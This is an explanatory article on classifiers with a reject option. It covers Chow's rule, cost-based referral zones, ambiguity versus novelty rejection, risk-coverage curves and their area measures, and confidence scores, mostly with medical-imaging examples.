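# Reject options in classifiers: when to pass a case on and when to put every case through one procedure

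## What is a reject option, and which cases is it for?

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. An email filter sorts messages into spam and ordinary mail, and a program that reads medical scans sorts them into "disease" and "no disease". Most classifiers return a class for every case, however doubtful. A classifier with a reject option can also return "no decision", and someone or something else then handles the case. "Reject" here means that the classifier gives no answer, not that a patient or loan applicant has been turned away. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) notes that the idea has several other names, including selective classification, classification with abstention and no-decision classification.

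### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

To build a program that reads breast scans for cancer, its makers give it many past scans with their correct diagnoses (the training data). A procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output fits those examples as well as possible. For a new scan, the program then computes a score, usually between 0 and 1, which the makers would like to read as the probability of cancer. To turn the score into a decision, somebody has to choose a decision threshold, say 0.5. The program reports cancer if the score is at or above the threshold and no cancer if it is below.

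Such a program can miss ill people or flag healthy ones, and a single error rate doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the program correctly flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it correctly clears. Both measures also apply to human readers. *AI calls the bluff*, a study of breast lesions, gives the counts for one radiologist, who recognised 37 of the malignant lesions, a sensitivity of about 71%. The same radiologist cleared 37 benign lesions and called another 25 malignant, a specificity of 37 in 62, or about 60%.

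Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, because more scans, both malignant and benign, are then classified as cancer. Changing the threshold doesn't make the doubtful scans less doubtful, and with only two possible answers, each must still be given one of them. The radiologist in that study was least confident about the benign lesions he or she called malignant, and the study's interpretation is that the radiologist played safe when in doubt.

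### A third answer

Some doctors who work with AI wish it had a third answer, "I don't know." Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed eleven Belgian physicians for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. One of them, a radiologist, complained: "The software will never say that it doesn't know." The physicians thought AI would be most valuable in the "gray zones" of diagnosis, which is also where they trusted it least.

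The formal definition is short. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field, describe a function m that takes a case x and returns either a class or the symbol ∅, for "no decision". The function has two parts, a predictor h, which produces a class, and a rejector, which determines whether that class goes out:

m(x) = ∅ if the rejector declines the case, and m(x) = h(x) otherwise.

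The simplest rejector declines a case if the probability of its most likely class is below some limit. Suppose the two classes are cancer and clear, and the limit is 0.8. The probability of cancer then has two thresholds instead of one, so a scan at 0.8 or more counts as cancer, a scan at 0.2 or less counts as clear, and a scan in between gets no decision.

*Two Machine Learning Models to Economize Glaucoma Screening Programs* uses a reject option in predicting who will develop glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The researchers mainly wanted to avoid telling people who would later develop glaucoma that they were safe, but their models were not accurate enough to do this for everyone. So they chose two cut-offs on the training sample, made no prediction for people who fell between them, and tested the cut-offs on new cases. False positives and false negatives both fell, but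 many people received no prediction, and the researchers recommend that these people join a screening programme anyway. The number of cases left without a prediction depends on the classifier and the cut-offs. In *Confidence-based classification of clinically significant prostate cancer on biparametric MRI*, a cut-off of 0.8 on a confidence score removed 442 of 2,303 images, about one in five.

The reject option began in 1957, when C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published a design for machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques. Agrawala (1977) reprinted the paper, with Chow's second on the subject, in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Worn print and electrical noise blur the signal, so Chow gave the machine a channel for each character and another for rejection. Each channel computed the expected loss from giving its answer, and the machine gave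 the answer with the smallest loss. Chow treated misread characters as the most serious concern because they pass unnoticed, whereas rejected ones get a second look.

Chow's second paper, written at IBM and published in 1970, gave a general theory of the tradeoff between errors and rejects. The theory is based on the rule of rejecting a case whenever its most probable class is not probable enough. Rejected characters went to "rescan or manual inspection". Chow also pointed out the drawback that the machine would have read some of the rejected characters correctly.

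### Ambiguity and novelty

Chow's theory assumed that every signal came from one of the known characters, blurred by noise with known statistics. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for a medical classifier, so later work separates two reasons for declining a case.

Ambiguity rejection means declining a case because the classifier cannot reliably tell which class it belongs to, while novelty rejection means declining a case because it is unlike the training data. The two need different remedies. More training data, the usual remedy in machine learning, works for some causes of rejection but not for others.

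Overlapping classes are the most obvious source of ambiguity. Suppose two patients' scans are identical in everything the classifier can measure, but one patient has a tumour and the other a harmless scar. Another hundred thousand scans of the same type would help the classifier estimate more precisely how often such scans mean cancer, say 45% of the time, but wouldn't move that figure towards 0 or 100%. A new measurement, such as a biopsy, might, so Hendrickx and colleagues suggest that overlap can be seen as a sign of missing information.

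A model can also be too simple for its task. If the true boundary between ill and healthy is a curve and the model can only draw straight lines, more data will place the line better but won't make it curve. A more flexible model can remove this ambiguity, but it usually needs more data and computing, and it is more likely to overfit, that is, to fit accidents in the training examples. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) adds mistakes in the training labels to these causes. More examples may dilute random mistakes, but if a clinic keeps making the same misdiagnosis, more of its records will contain the same mistake.

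More data often does solve the problem of novelty, provided it is the right data. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, mention a medical system that withholds its prediction when a patient is younger than the patients in the training set. If that patient is a child, adding scans of children to the training set would help, but adding more scans of older people would not. The right data would also help with a rare disease, though examples may take years to collect, and with a population that has changed since training, though it may change again. A broken sensor also produces novel images, but the sensible response is to mend the sensor.

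The surveys separate ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection in slightly different ways. Ruggieri and Pugnana tie ambiguity rejection to irreducible uncertainty, the inherent randomness of events, and novelty rejection to uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. Under that scheme, the error of a too-simple model is reducible, but Hendrickx and colleagues class it as ambiguity. This wider definition is more useful for deciding what to do with a declined case, but a case it labels ambiguous may still be resolvable. Even when classes truly overlap, the uncertainty is irreducible only relative to the measurements the classifier receives.

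Ambiguous scans usually lie near the boundary between the classes, where the score is close to the threshold. A novel scan can lie anywhere, including far from the boundary, where an extreme score makes the prediction look safe. A rejector that uses only the score may therefore accept it. A rejector that only compares the new scan with the training data can catch novelty but, as Hendrickx and colleagues explain, cannot detect ambiguity, because that requires the predictor's output.

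Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues get both kinds of rejection from a single procedure, conformal prediction. For each class, the procedure tests how unusual the new case would look beside the earlier examples if it belonged to that class. It keeps the classes that pass. If one class remains, the classifier gives that answer. If both remain, it declines for ambiguity, and if neither remains, it declines for novelty. The outcome depends partly on the error rate the user permits. As that rate rises, classes drop out, so the same scan can go from ambiguous to decided to novel.

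For some purposes, it may not matter whether a case is ambiguous or novel. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* proposes "accuracy rejection", which declines any case the classifier cannot decide without letting accuracy fall below a chosen level. This is a reasonable way to protect the classifier's accuracy, but it doesn't indicate who or what should take the case next.

### Where a declined case goes

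Deferral means passing a declined case to another decision-maker or procedure, called the fallback. The three main kinds of fallback are a human expert, a further test and another algorithm.

An expert may have information that the classifier lacks, such as the patient's history, or may have seen the rare disease before. A further test supplies a missing measurement. Ruggieri and Pugnana give the example of a doctor who withholds a diagnosis because the test results are contradictory, which may prompt new tests or a consultation with colleagues. Another algorithm can help when the first one was the source of the problem. Ruggieri and Pugnana also describe using one predictor that needs only a few measurements for most cases, and a second that uses all the measurements for the difficult ones. If the second algorithm uses only the same measurements as the first, and the classes overlap on those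 measurements, the overlap will remain.

The alternative is uniform processing, which puts every case through the same procedure. The procedure need not be an algorithm. A hospital uses uniform processing if it has two radiologists read every scan, or if it has a program read every scan and acts on all its answers. A reject rule applies the same cut-offs to everyone, but it is not uniform processing, because some patients get a program's verdict and others get a radiologist's. A hospital might prefer a single procedure because its experts do no better than the program on the hard scans, or because it thinks that two patients with the same complaint should have the same examination.

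### Ten thousand scans

In an invented example, a classifier reads 10,000 scans and gets 500 wrong, an error rate of 5%. With a reject option, it declines to classify 1,000 of the scans, including 300 of the 500 it got wrong.

Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier decides itself, here 9,000 in 10,000, or 90%. Selective error is the error rate on those cases, here 200 in 9,000, or 2.2%. The improvement depends on which scans the classifier declines. Declining a thousand scans at random would remove about 50 errors and leave 450 in 9,000, which is still 5%. In the example, the classifier had 30% of the declined scans wrong. It had the other 700 right, and losing those correct decisions is the drawback that Chow described.

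Alshamlan (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, reports a real case with the same structure. The classifier got 34 of 1,000 images wrong. A rejection rule withheld 18 images, 12 of which were errors, so coverage was 98.2% and selective error fell from 3.4% to 2.24% (22 of 982). The rule was good at selecting errors, since two thirds of the images it withheld were misclassified, but it missed most of the errors. A perfect rejector that withheld 18 images would still have left 16 errors. Alshamlan rightly calls the finding exploratory, because it rests on one pair of thresholds, there is no record of which data were used to choose them, and all the test images came from the same collection as the training images.

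A low selective error means little unless coverage is reported with it, because, as Alshamlan points out, one can always raise accuracy on the retained cases by discarding enough of the others. It also doesn't show which errors remain. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a classifier for images of the digestive tract was 85.2% accurate when it kept only the quarter of cases about which it was most confident, compared with 68.3% on the full set. Most of the gain came from correctly clearing normal images. Sensitivity on the retained quarter was only 61%, so the classifier still missed nearly four in ten of the abnormal images it kept, and most of the abnormalities still to be found were in the three quarters it passed on.

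The 2.2% in the invented example has the same gap. It covers only 9,000 scans and leaves out the other 1,000, whose patients still need an answer. Whole-system error is the classifier's 200 remaining errors plus the fallback's errors, divided by all 10,000 scans. It ranges from 2% if the fallback is always right to 12% if it is always wrong. The classifier's error with no reject option was 5%, so adding the option could lower or raise the overall error, depending on the fallback.

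## When should a classifier decline to decide?

A classifier should decline a case when the expected loss from its best answer is greater than the loss from passing the case on. Chow turned this comparison into a rule in which the user sets only one number, the loss from a rejection. The rule assumes that the classifier's probabilities are correct, and the loss from a rejection can be hard to set.

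### Chow's rule

Let a correct answer cost 0, an error 1 and a rejection c. If c is 0.2, passing five scans to a radiologist is as bad as getting one scan wrong. Now take a scan whose most likely class has probability p. If the classifier answers with that class, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering is 1 − p. Declining costs c, whatever the scan shows. Declining is therefore cheaper when 1 − p is greater than c, which gives the rule:

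decline if p < 1 − c.

With c = 0.2, the classifier declines every scan whose most likely class has a probability p below 0.8. If p is exactly 1 − c, deciding and declining have the same expected loss. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) note in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that the classifier can then do either.

A reject option is useless if the penalty for rejecting a case is too high relative to the penalty for an error, which is set to 1 here. With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a classifier never rejects a case if the penalty for doing so is 0.5 or more. With ten classes, such as the digits on a cheque, the most likely one may have a probability of little more than 0.1, so rejection can be worthwhile at penalties up to 0.9.

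### Errors against rejections

Take the 10,000 invented scans again, of which the classifier gets 500 wrong, and suppose they fall into four groups.

| Group | Scans | Chance that the classifier is wrong | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.5% | 30 |
| B | 2,000 | 3% | 60 |
| C | 1,000 | 11% | 110 |
| D | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |

At c = 0.2, the classifier should decline only group D. The 200 remaining errors and the 1,000 rejections give a total loss of 400, compared with 500 for deciding every scan. If c falls to 0.1, it should decline group C too, but this only reduces the total loss from 300 to 290. The gain is always small for cases close to the limit, because answering and declining them lead to nearly the same loss.

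Further rejections remove fewer errors. The first 1,000 remove 300 errors, the next 1,000 remove 110, and the 2,000 scans of group B would remove only 60. Hellman and Raviv's *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970) describes the same tradeoff, where a stricter limit means more rejections and fewer errors. It also derives a ceiling on the number of rejections. Under Chow's rule, every declined case has an error probability above c. If the classifier declines a share R of all cases, deciding them would have led to errors on at least c × R of all cases. This cannot exceed E, the classifier's error rate without a reject option, so R is at most E/c. For a classifier with a 5% error rate and c = 0.2, the ceiling is 25%, which a clinic could use to plan its staffing. At c = 0.02, the formula gives 250%, which sets no useful limit because R cannot exceed 100% anyway.

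Chow's theory also lets us calculate the error rate from the rejection rates alone. The classifier in the example declines 10% of scans at c = 0.2 and 20% at c = 0.1. The extra 1,000 scans must each have an error probability between 0.1 and 0.2, so they contain between 100 and 200 errors. Repeating this over steps in c that are as small as possible, and adding up the errors, gives the error rate without anyone checking a diagnosis. But if the probabilities are wrong, the calculated error rate will be wrong too, and nothing in the calculation will show it.

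No other rule leaves fewer expected errors than Chow's rule for the same number of rejections. Suppose another rule declines a scan from group B and decides one from group D. Deciding the first and declining the second would keep the number of rejections the same and remove 0.27 expected errors. No such swap can improve Chow's rule. The rule therefore makes the best use of the measurements the classifier already has, assuming that all errors are equally bad and every rejection carries the same penalty, c. That penalty must also account for any errors the fallback makes.

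### When one mistake is worse than another

In medicine, errors are rarely equally bad. Suppose a missed disease carries a loss of 100, a false alarm 10 and a referral to a specialist 2, and let p now be the probability of disease. The expected loss is 100p for clearing the patient and 10(1 − p) for reporting disease.

| Probability of disease | Clear | Report disease | Refer | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
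| 0.01 | 1 | 9.9 | 2 | clear |
| 0.05 | 5 | 9.5 | 2 | refer |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5 | 2 | refer |
| 0.85 | 85 | 1.5 | 2 | report disease |

Referring has a lower expected loss than clearing when 100p is more than 2, so when p is above 0.02, and a lower expected loss than reporting disease when 10(1 − p) is more than 2, so when p is below 0.80. The program should therefore refer everyone whose p is between 0.02 and 0.80.

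The referral zone is lopsided. The program refers a patient with a 5% probability of disease, although it is 95% sure that the patient is healthy, but it decides the case of a patient with an 85% probability, when it is only 85% sure that the patient has the disease. A single limit on the highest class probability, as in Chow's rule, cannot produce this result. When errors have unequal costs, the program should compare the cost of a referral with the expected cost of the best available answer, which is 5 for the first patient and 1.5 for the second.

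Without referral, the two answers have the same expected cost when 100p = 10(1 − p), which gives a single threshold of p = 10/110, or about 0.09. At that threshold, either answer has an expected cost of about 9.1. This is the highest expected cost for any patient who gets the lower-cost answer, so a referral that costs more than 9.1 is never worthwhile. The referral zone shrinks from both ends as the cost of referral rises. It runs from 0.05 to 0.50 when a referral costs 5, and from 0.09 to 0.10 when it costs 9. In general, if a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, the zone exists only while a referral costs less than MF/(M + F).

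The reject zone can also vanish when correct answers bring large benefits, because referring a case gives up the benefit of getting it right. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, tested seven sets of penalties and benefits on medical records of 768 women of Pima heritage, 268 of whom had diabetes. Each rejection carried a penalty of 12.5. Four of the seven settings had no reject zone. A zone appeared when the penalties for errors were large compared with the benefits of correct answers. In one such setting, the penalty was 200 for a missed case and 100 for a false alarm, while the benefit of a correct answer was 50 for an ill woman and 25 for a healthy one. The classifier declined to decide for about half of the women, and the average result per woman improved from −7.2 to −4.0. That is a modest gain for so many referrals, and it comes from a small test set,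 since only a fifth of the records were left for choosing the thresholds and testing them.

Tortorella chose the thresholds from the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of healthy people wrongly flagged at every threshold. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) objects to using such rates for choosing treatments. Sensitivity is measured among people known to be ill, whereas a doctor needs the probability that this particular patient is ill. The threshold should also depend on the patient's welfare, so it may differ between patients. Tortorella's method partly meets the objection, because it combines the two rates with how common the disease is and how good or bad each outcome is. But it gives everyone the same thresholds, even if a missed disease would harm a patient of forty far more than a patient of ninety.

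A rule can set the penalties case by case. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models, the programs behind chatbots. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one loses L, and refusing an answerable question loses a fixed amount, usually 2. L differs between questions. When the refusal penalty is 2, a model should answer if its probability of being right is at least (L − 2)/(1 + L), which is 73% for L = 10 and 97% for L = 100.

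The researchers tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which no model should have answered. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%, but Gemini had the better overall score, 0.82 compared with 0.73. It refused 92% of the questions it should have refused, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol refused 62%. The more accurate system can therefore be worse at deciding when to answer, but the size of the gap depends on the mix of questions, and this mix favours cautious models. Other language models estimated the costs, and their ranking agreed fairly well with human judgements on a sample (a correlation of 0.71).

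### When the probabilities are wrong

Every threshold so far assumes that predictions with a stated probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Estimating these probabilities is a separate problem, but even a good estimate may be off.

Suppose errors are again equally bad and c = 0.2, so the limit is 0.8, but the program overstates the probability of cancer. Of the scans to which it gives a cancer probability of 0.85, only 70% show cancer. Of the scans it calls clear with a probability of 0.75, 90% are clear. Under Chow's rule, the program gives the cancer reports, which are wrong 30% of the time, and withholds the clear ones, which are wrong only 10% of the time. Raising the limit for both answers to 0.9 would stop the bad cancer reports, but the program would withhold even more of the good clear ones. Lowering it would let through more good clear reports, but also more bad cancer reports.

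Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors, and they propose a separate limit for each class. In the example, the program would need more than 0.85 to report cancer and less than 0.75 to report a clear scan. They found that separate limits had advantages in classifying remote-sensing images. With correct probabilities and equal costs, the best limits for the two classes would be the same, so separate limits serve only to correct errors in the program's probabilities. Each limit applies to every case in its class, even if the errors affect only some of them. If the program overstates the probability of cancer only in younger women, a higher limit for all cancer reports will also make it decline good reports on older women.

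If the classifier's scores in Tortorella's data had been true probabilities, the costs described above would have put the reject zone between 0.17 and 0.58. Thresholds chosen from the classifier's actual performance widened it to between 0.10 and 0.70. With so few records, some of this difference may be due to chance.

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) reports a more drastic failure. It tested programs that send computer support requests to the right team. The penalty was 0 for a correct decision, 1 for a deferral and 5 for an error, so the break-even rule is to defer any ticket with an error probability above 0.2. In seven set-ups that used a prompted language model, this rule deferred every ticket. The models' confidence was too unreliable to identify tickets that were safe to automate, so deferring everything at least prevented errors. For four classifiers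 trained on the task, the researchers chose thresholds using a separate set of tickets with known answers, which lowered the penalty for all four. If a clinic has enough cases with confirmed diagnoses, using those cases to choose thresholds is safer than calculating thresholds from penalties and trusting the program's probabilities.

### Fixing the coverage or the error

Setting a penalty for rejections means measuring them on the same scale as errors. Franc and colleagues observe that this is difficult when the two come in different units, such as a radiologist's minutes and a patient's missed cancer. They analyse two formulations that don't require a penalty. A clinic can fix the coverage and minimise the selective error, or it can limit the selective error and maximise the coverage.

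Suppose a clinic's radiologists can read 1,500 of the 10,000 scans, so the program has to decide 85%. The best policy is to decline the scans with the highest risk of error, which means all of group D and half of group C. Nothing distinguishes the scans within group C, so the program picks that half at random. It then makes 145 errors in 8,500 decisions, an error rate of 1.7%.

Now suppose the clinic tolerates a selective error of 2%. The program can decide groups A and B, with 90 errors in 8,000 scans, and then add scans from group C until the average error reaches 2%. That happens after about 778 scans, at a coverage of 88%. Each of those added scans has an 11% chance of error, yet the clinic might truthfully tell the patients that the program's error rate is 2%, because the target limits only the average over all accepted cases.

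Franc and colleagues prove that all three formulations lead to the same kind of rule. The classifier ranks cases by expected loss, accepts those below a limit, declines those above it and, if necessary, chooses at random among those exactly on it. The formulations differ only in how they set the limit, so a clinic that fixes its coverage also implicitly decides how bad a referral is relative to an error. In the example, room for another 100 referrals would prevent 11 errors, so the clinic is acting as if a referral were as bad as 0.11 of an error. Working out this figure is a useful check on staffing, because the clinic has too many radiologists on the task if a referral is really worse than that, and too few if it is less bad. Lei and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for language models, where a cap on unnecessary refusals works like a fixed penalty for each one.

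The choice between the formulations matters more when the patients change. A limit derived from a price stays right as long as the price and the probabilities do, however many doubtful cases arrive. The limits for a fixed coverage or a fixed error depend on the mix of cases. If the clinic starts to receive twice as many doubtful scans, a program that must keep its coverage at 85% will have to decide some of the kind it used to pass on. A program that must keep its error at 2% will pass on more scans, perhaps more than the radiologists can read.

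A clinic can also set an accuracy target for the decided cases that no choice of cases could meet. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) check for this in *One Score, Two Decisions* with a ceiling. Accuracy on the decided cases cannot exceed accuracy on all cases divided by the coverage, because the decided cases cannot include more correct answers than the classifier gave in total. They tested eight small language models on patients with very rare diseases, and none put the right diagnosis first in more than 4.6% of cases. Even with a perfect choice of which tenth of the cases to decide, such a model would be right in at most 46% of them. Larger models put the right diagnosis first in 16 to 22% of cases, so the ceiling does not limit their accuracy at that coverage.

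Real systems usually fall well below the ceiling. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measures the gap at each coverage. In the example, the classifier gets 500 of 10,000 scans wrong and declines 1,000, so it could in principle decline all its errors. The gap at 90% coverage is therefore the whole selective error of 2.2%. Part of the gap may be impossible to close, because the ceiling is calculated as if a perfect confidence score could identify every error, even where the classes overlap.

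### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective error at every coverage, so a clinic can see its options before it chooses a limit. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes the usual way to draw one. The researchers rank the test cases by the classifier's confidence, keep the most confident fraction and calculate the error rate among those cases. They repeat this for every fraction, from a single case to the whole test set. In the four-group example, the selective error is 0.5% at 60% coverage, 1.1% at 80%, 2.2% at 90% and 5% at 100%. If the program declined scans at random, the curve would be flat at 5%.

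Researchers often compare systems by the area under this curve, called AURC, where lower is better. AURC is the selective error averaged over all coverage levels. Franc and colleagues explain that it is the error to expect if coverage is chosen at random, with every value equally likely, but no clinic chooses its coverage that way.

Consider two invented systems that each get 5% of all scans wrong.

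| Coverage | Selective error, system 1 | Selective error, system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 40% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Average | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The two systems have the same average over these five levels, which roughly approximates the area. A hospital with enough radiologists to read 60% of the scans should choose system 1, which would make 16 errors in the 4,000 scans it decides, compared with 48 for system 2. A rural clinic that can refer only 20% should choose system 2, which would make 104 errors in 8,000 scans, compared with 272 for system 1.

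Crossing curves also occur in real data. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports an experiment in which a deferral policy did better at coverages of 50 to 70% but worse at 80%, where it missed more of the critical cases. The area under its curve still looked favourable. *Trust, or Don't Predict* (2025) warns that two models with the same area can have their errors distributed quite differently across confidence levels, and that this difference is visible only in the full curve.

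### Disputes about the area

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the area under the risk-coverage curve gives too much weight to a few confident errors. If the classifier keeps only its most confident case and that case is wrong, the selective error is 100%, and this goes into the average. In a test set of 1,000 cases, an error on the most confident case counts about eleven times as much as an error on the 500th. On a standard set of small photographs, a method that was less accurate and worse at ranking its errors scored better on this measure, because of a handful of confident errors on photographs that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

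Their alternative divides the number of errors among the accepted cases by the total number of cases. For the 10,000 scans at 90% coverage, that is 200 in 10,000, or 2%. This is also the error rate of the whole system if the fallback is always right. The area under the new curve, AUGRC, gives an error on the most confident case about twice the weight of an error on a case in the middle of the confidence ranking. When the researchers used it to re-rank 13 methods, the top three changed on five of six data sets.

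AUGRC is a better measure for researchers developing methods, but it doesn't solve the clinics' problem because it still averages over every coverage. Of the two systems in the table, system 2 would score better (1.5% compared with 1.7%), which is the wrong choice for the hospital with many radiologists. By Traub and colleagues' formula, AUGRC depends only on overall accuracy and on how often a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. If two systems are equally accurate, AUGRC therefore provides no information beyond how often that happens. For applications where some coverages are irrelevant, Traub and colleagues suggest using a partial area.

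More recent criticism concerns costs. Lei and colleagues prove that if two systems make errors at the same places in their rankings, they have the same curve and the same area, however serious the errors are. For example, one system's confident errors might be missed cancers, with a cost of 100 each, and the other's might be false alarms, with a cost of 10 each. The area can even favour the system whose errors do more harm. Their own measure includes the cost of each error in the curve, but it still averages over all coverages. *ECUASₙ* (2026) faults AURC for not rewarding confidence scores that a person can interpret. AURC uses only the order of the cases, so a system that reports 0.99 for everything it gets right and 0.98 for everything it gets wrong would have a perfect ranking, but a doctor would learn little from its scores. The proposed replacement averages the expected cost over a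 range of rejection costs instead of coverages, which may be more natural for a clinic that knows roughly what a rejection costs.

Even the plain area is hard to compare between studies. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), which repeated an earlier study of language models, found that the original had not stated the range of coverage used to calculate its areas. One of the original figures suggested that the area stopped at 74% coverage, but another suggested that it did not. The main comparison came out the same way over either range, though the difference was smaller over the shorter one. According to the Pap smear study, the area also changes if researchers pool the results of several test rounds instead of averaging the rounds. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) reports that small test sets also bias the area,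 although the bias shrinks as the number of cases grows.

A clinic can avoid most of these disputes by comparing systems at the error rate it tolerates. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of programs that identify molecules, reports both the area and the coverage each method reaches at a chosen error rate, and checks on new cases that the error stays within the target. In the invented comparison, a clinic that tolerates a selective error of 1% could let system 1 decide 60% of its scans, while system 2 would exceed that rate at every coverage in the table. If the clinic tolerates 1.5%, system 2 could decide 80% and system 1 only a little more than 60%.

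## How can a system tell which cases it will get wrong?

Most systems use the classifier's confidence to pick out the cases it may get wrong. On scans that resemble the training data, wrong answers usually have lower confidence than correct ones, so declining to classify the cases with the lowest confidence removes errors. This works less well on scans that differ from the training data, and even on familiar scans, some wrong answers have as much confidence as correct ones. Other scores can help with novel cases, but none finds every error.

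### Three places for the rejector

A rejector can sit before the classifier, after it or inside it, and Hendrickx and colleagues set out what each design can do.

A separate filter examines each scan before the classifier does. It might compare a chest X-ray with the training X-rays and decline it if it looks too different. A hospital can add such a filter to a classifier it has bought without knowing how the classifier works, and staff can easily see why a scan was declined. The filter also saves computing because the classifier never processes declined scans. Because a filter has no access to the classifier's answer, designers mostly use it to catch scans unlike the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues found only a handful of attempts to make one catch ambiguous scans.

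The second design lets the classifier answer first and then checks its confidence. This can catch ambiguous scans and works with an existing classifier. It is only as good as the confidence score, but the score needn't be a correct probability. It is often enough that wrong answers tend to score lower than correct ones, because the threshold can then be set where it best separates the two.

The third design trains one model to predict and reject together. If the examples the model will reject can be identified during training, the model no longer has to be fitted to them, which may improve its answers on the rest. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) names SelectiveNet, a 2019 system, as the first to build rejection into a neural network in this way. Joint training needs a specially designed algorithm and usually more computing. Changing the share of rejected cases can mean training the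 whole model again, which is awkward for a clinic that has three radiologists to review those cases one month and two the next.

The trained rejector may not be the most useful part of such a model for predicting errors. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained models with SelectiveNet's method, discarded the rejectors and used the ordinary output confidence instead. This confidence was still a strong guide to errors. A hospital with a working classifier therefore has good reason to start with a check on the output, and it can add a novelty filter before the classifier.

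### Confidence scores for ambiguous cases

A neural network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, so they can be read as probabilities. The simplest confidence score is the largest of these numbers.

With more than two classes, it can also matter how the rest of the probability is spread. Entropy, which is −Σ p ln p summed over the classes, measures this and is higher when the probability is more spread out. Suppose a program gives a brain scan a 65% probability of one tumour type. The entropy is 0.65 if the other 35% all goes to a second type, and 1.03 if it is divided equally among three other classes. Alshamlan's rule for brain-tumour images withheld any image with a confidence below 0.6 or an entropy above 1.0, so it would accept the scan in the first case and withhold it in the second. With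 two classes, the largest probability and the entropy always rank cases in the same order, so a clinic can use either.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It is separate from ranking, and Chow's rule depends on it. Researchers usually measure it with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

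A common way to correct overconfident probabilities is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, chosen to fit a set of cases with known answers. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, the fitted divisor was about 3 for images with unfamiliar resolutions, which turns a stated probability of 95% into 73%. The expected calibration error fell from 0.172 to about 0.04, but the classifier was no better at telling abnormal images from normal ones, because dividing every logit by the same number leaves a two-class ranking unchanged. A clinic that defers the least confident half of its images would therefore defer the same ones after scaling, while a clinic that defers every image with a confidence below 0.8 would defer many more. The method also requires known diagnoses for some of the new images, and the paper's repeated tests used 30% of them for fitting.

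An ensemble gets a confidence score from several models trained on different parts of the data. If the models disagree about a scan, or if their average probability is near 0.5, the system declines it. In the endoscopy study, any two of the five models gave different answers on about a fifth of the images. Accuracy on the most confident quarter of the images was 85.2% when they were selected by the ensemble's entropy, compared with 84.3% when they were selected by a single model's confidence. This gain is small, given that it requires training and running five models.

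Dropout sampling runs one network on the same scan many times, switching off a different random selection of its internal units each time, and measures how much the answers vary. This takes less computation than training several models, though each scan still needs several runs.

Another approach is to alter the image slightly and check whether the predicted class changes. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild changes, including rotation, noise and blur, and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. They measured how well this detects errors using AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores better than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. On unaltered test data, their combined stability score did worse than plain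 confidence in every family of models. In one family, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, although it took 8 to 15 times as much computing.

Running the classifier again on slightly altered copies of an image probably mostly repeats a measurement that the first run already provides. A small change to the image can change the answer only if it moves the logits by more than the gap between the top two classes, and the size of that gap is already in the classifier's output.

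### Distance and density scores for novel cases

A novel scan can get an extreme probability, so the system has to compare it with the training data to catch it. A distance score measures how far the new case is from its nearest neighbours among the training cases, or from the average of the class the classifier chose. A density score estimates how common similar cases were in training, and the system declines those that were rare. A related method, the one-class classifier, draws a boundary around the training cases and declines everything outside it.

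These scores are hard to use on images, which contain many measurements. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that estimating a density over many measurements takes either an enormous training set or strong assumptions about how the measurements are related. Setting the threshold is also difficult if the training data contain no strange cases. Some novelty detectors never give a new case a higher score than the most unusual training case. With such a detector, the system declines nothing if the threshold is above all the training scores, and declines ordinary cases as well as strange ones if the threshold is lower.

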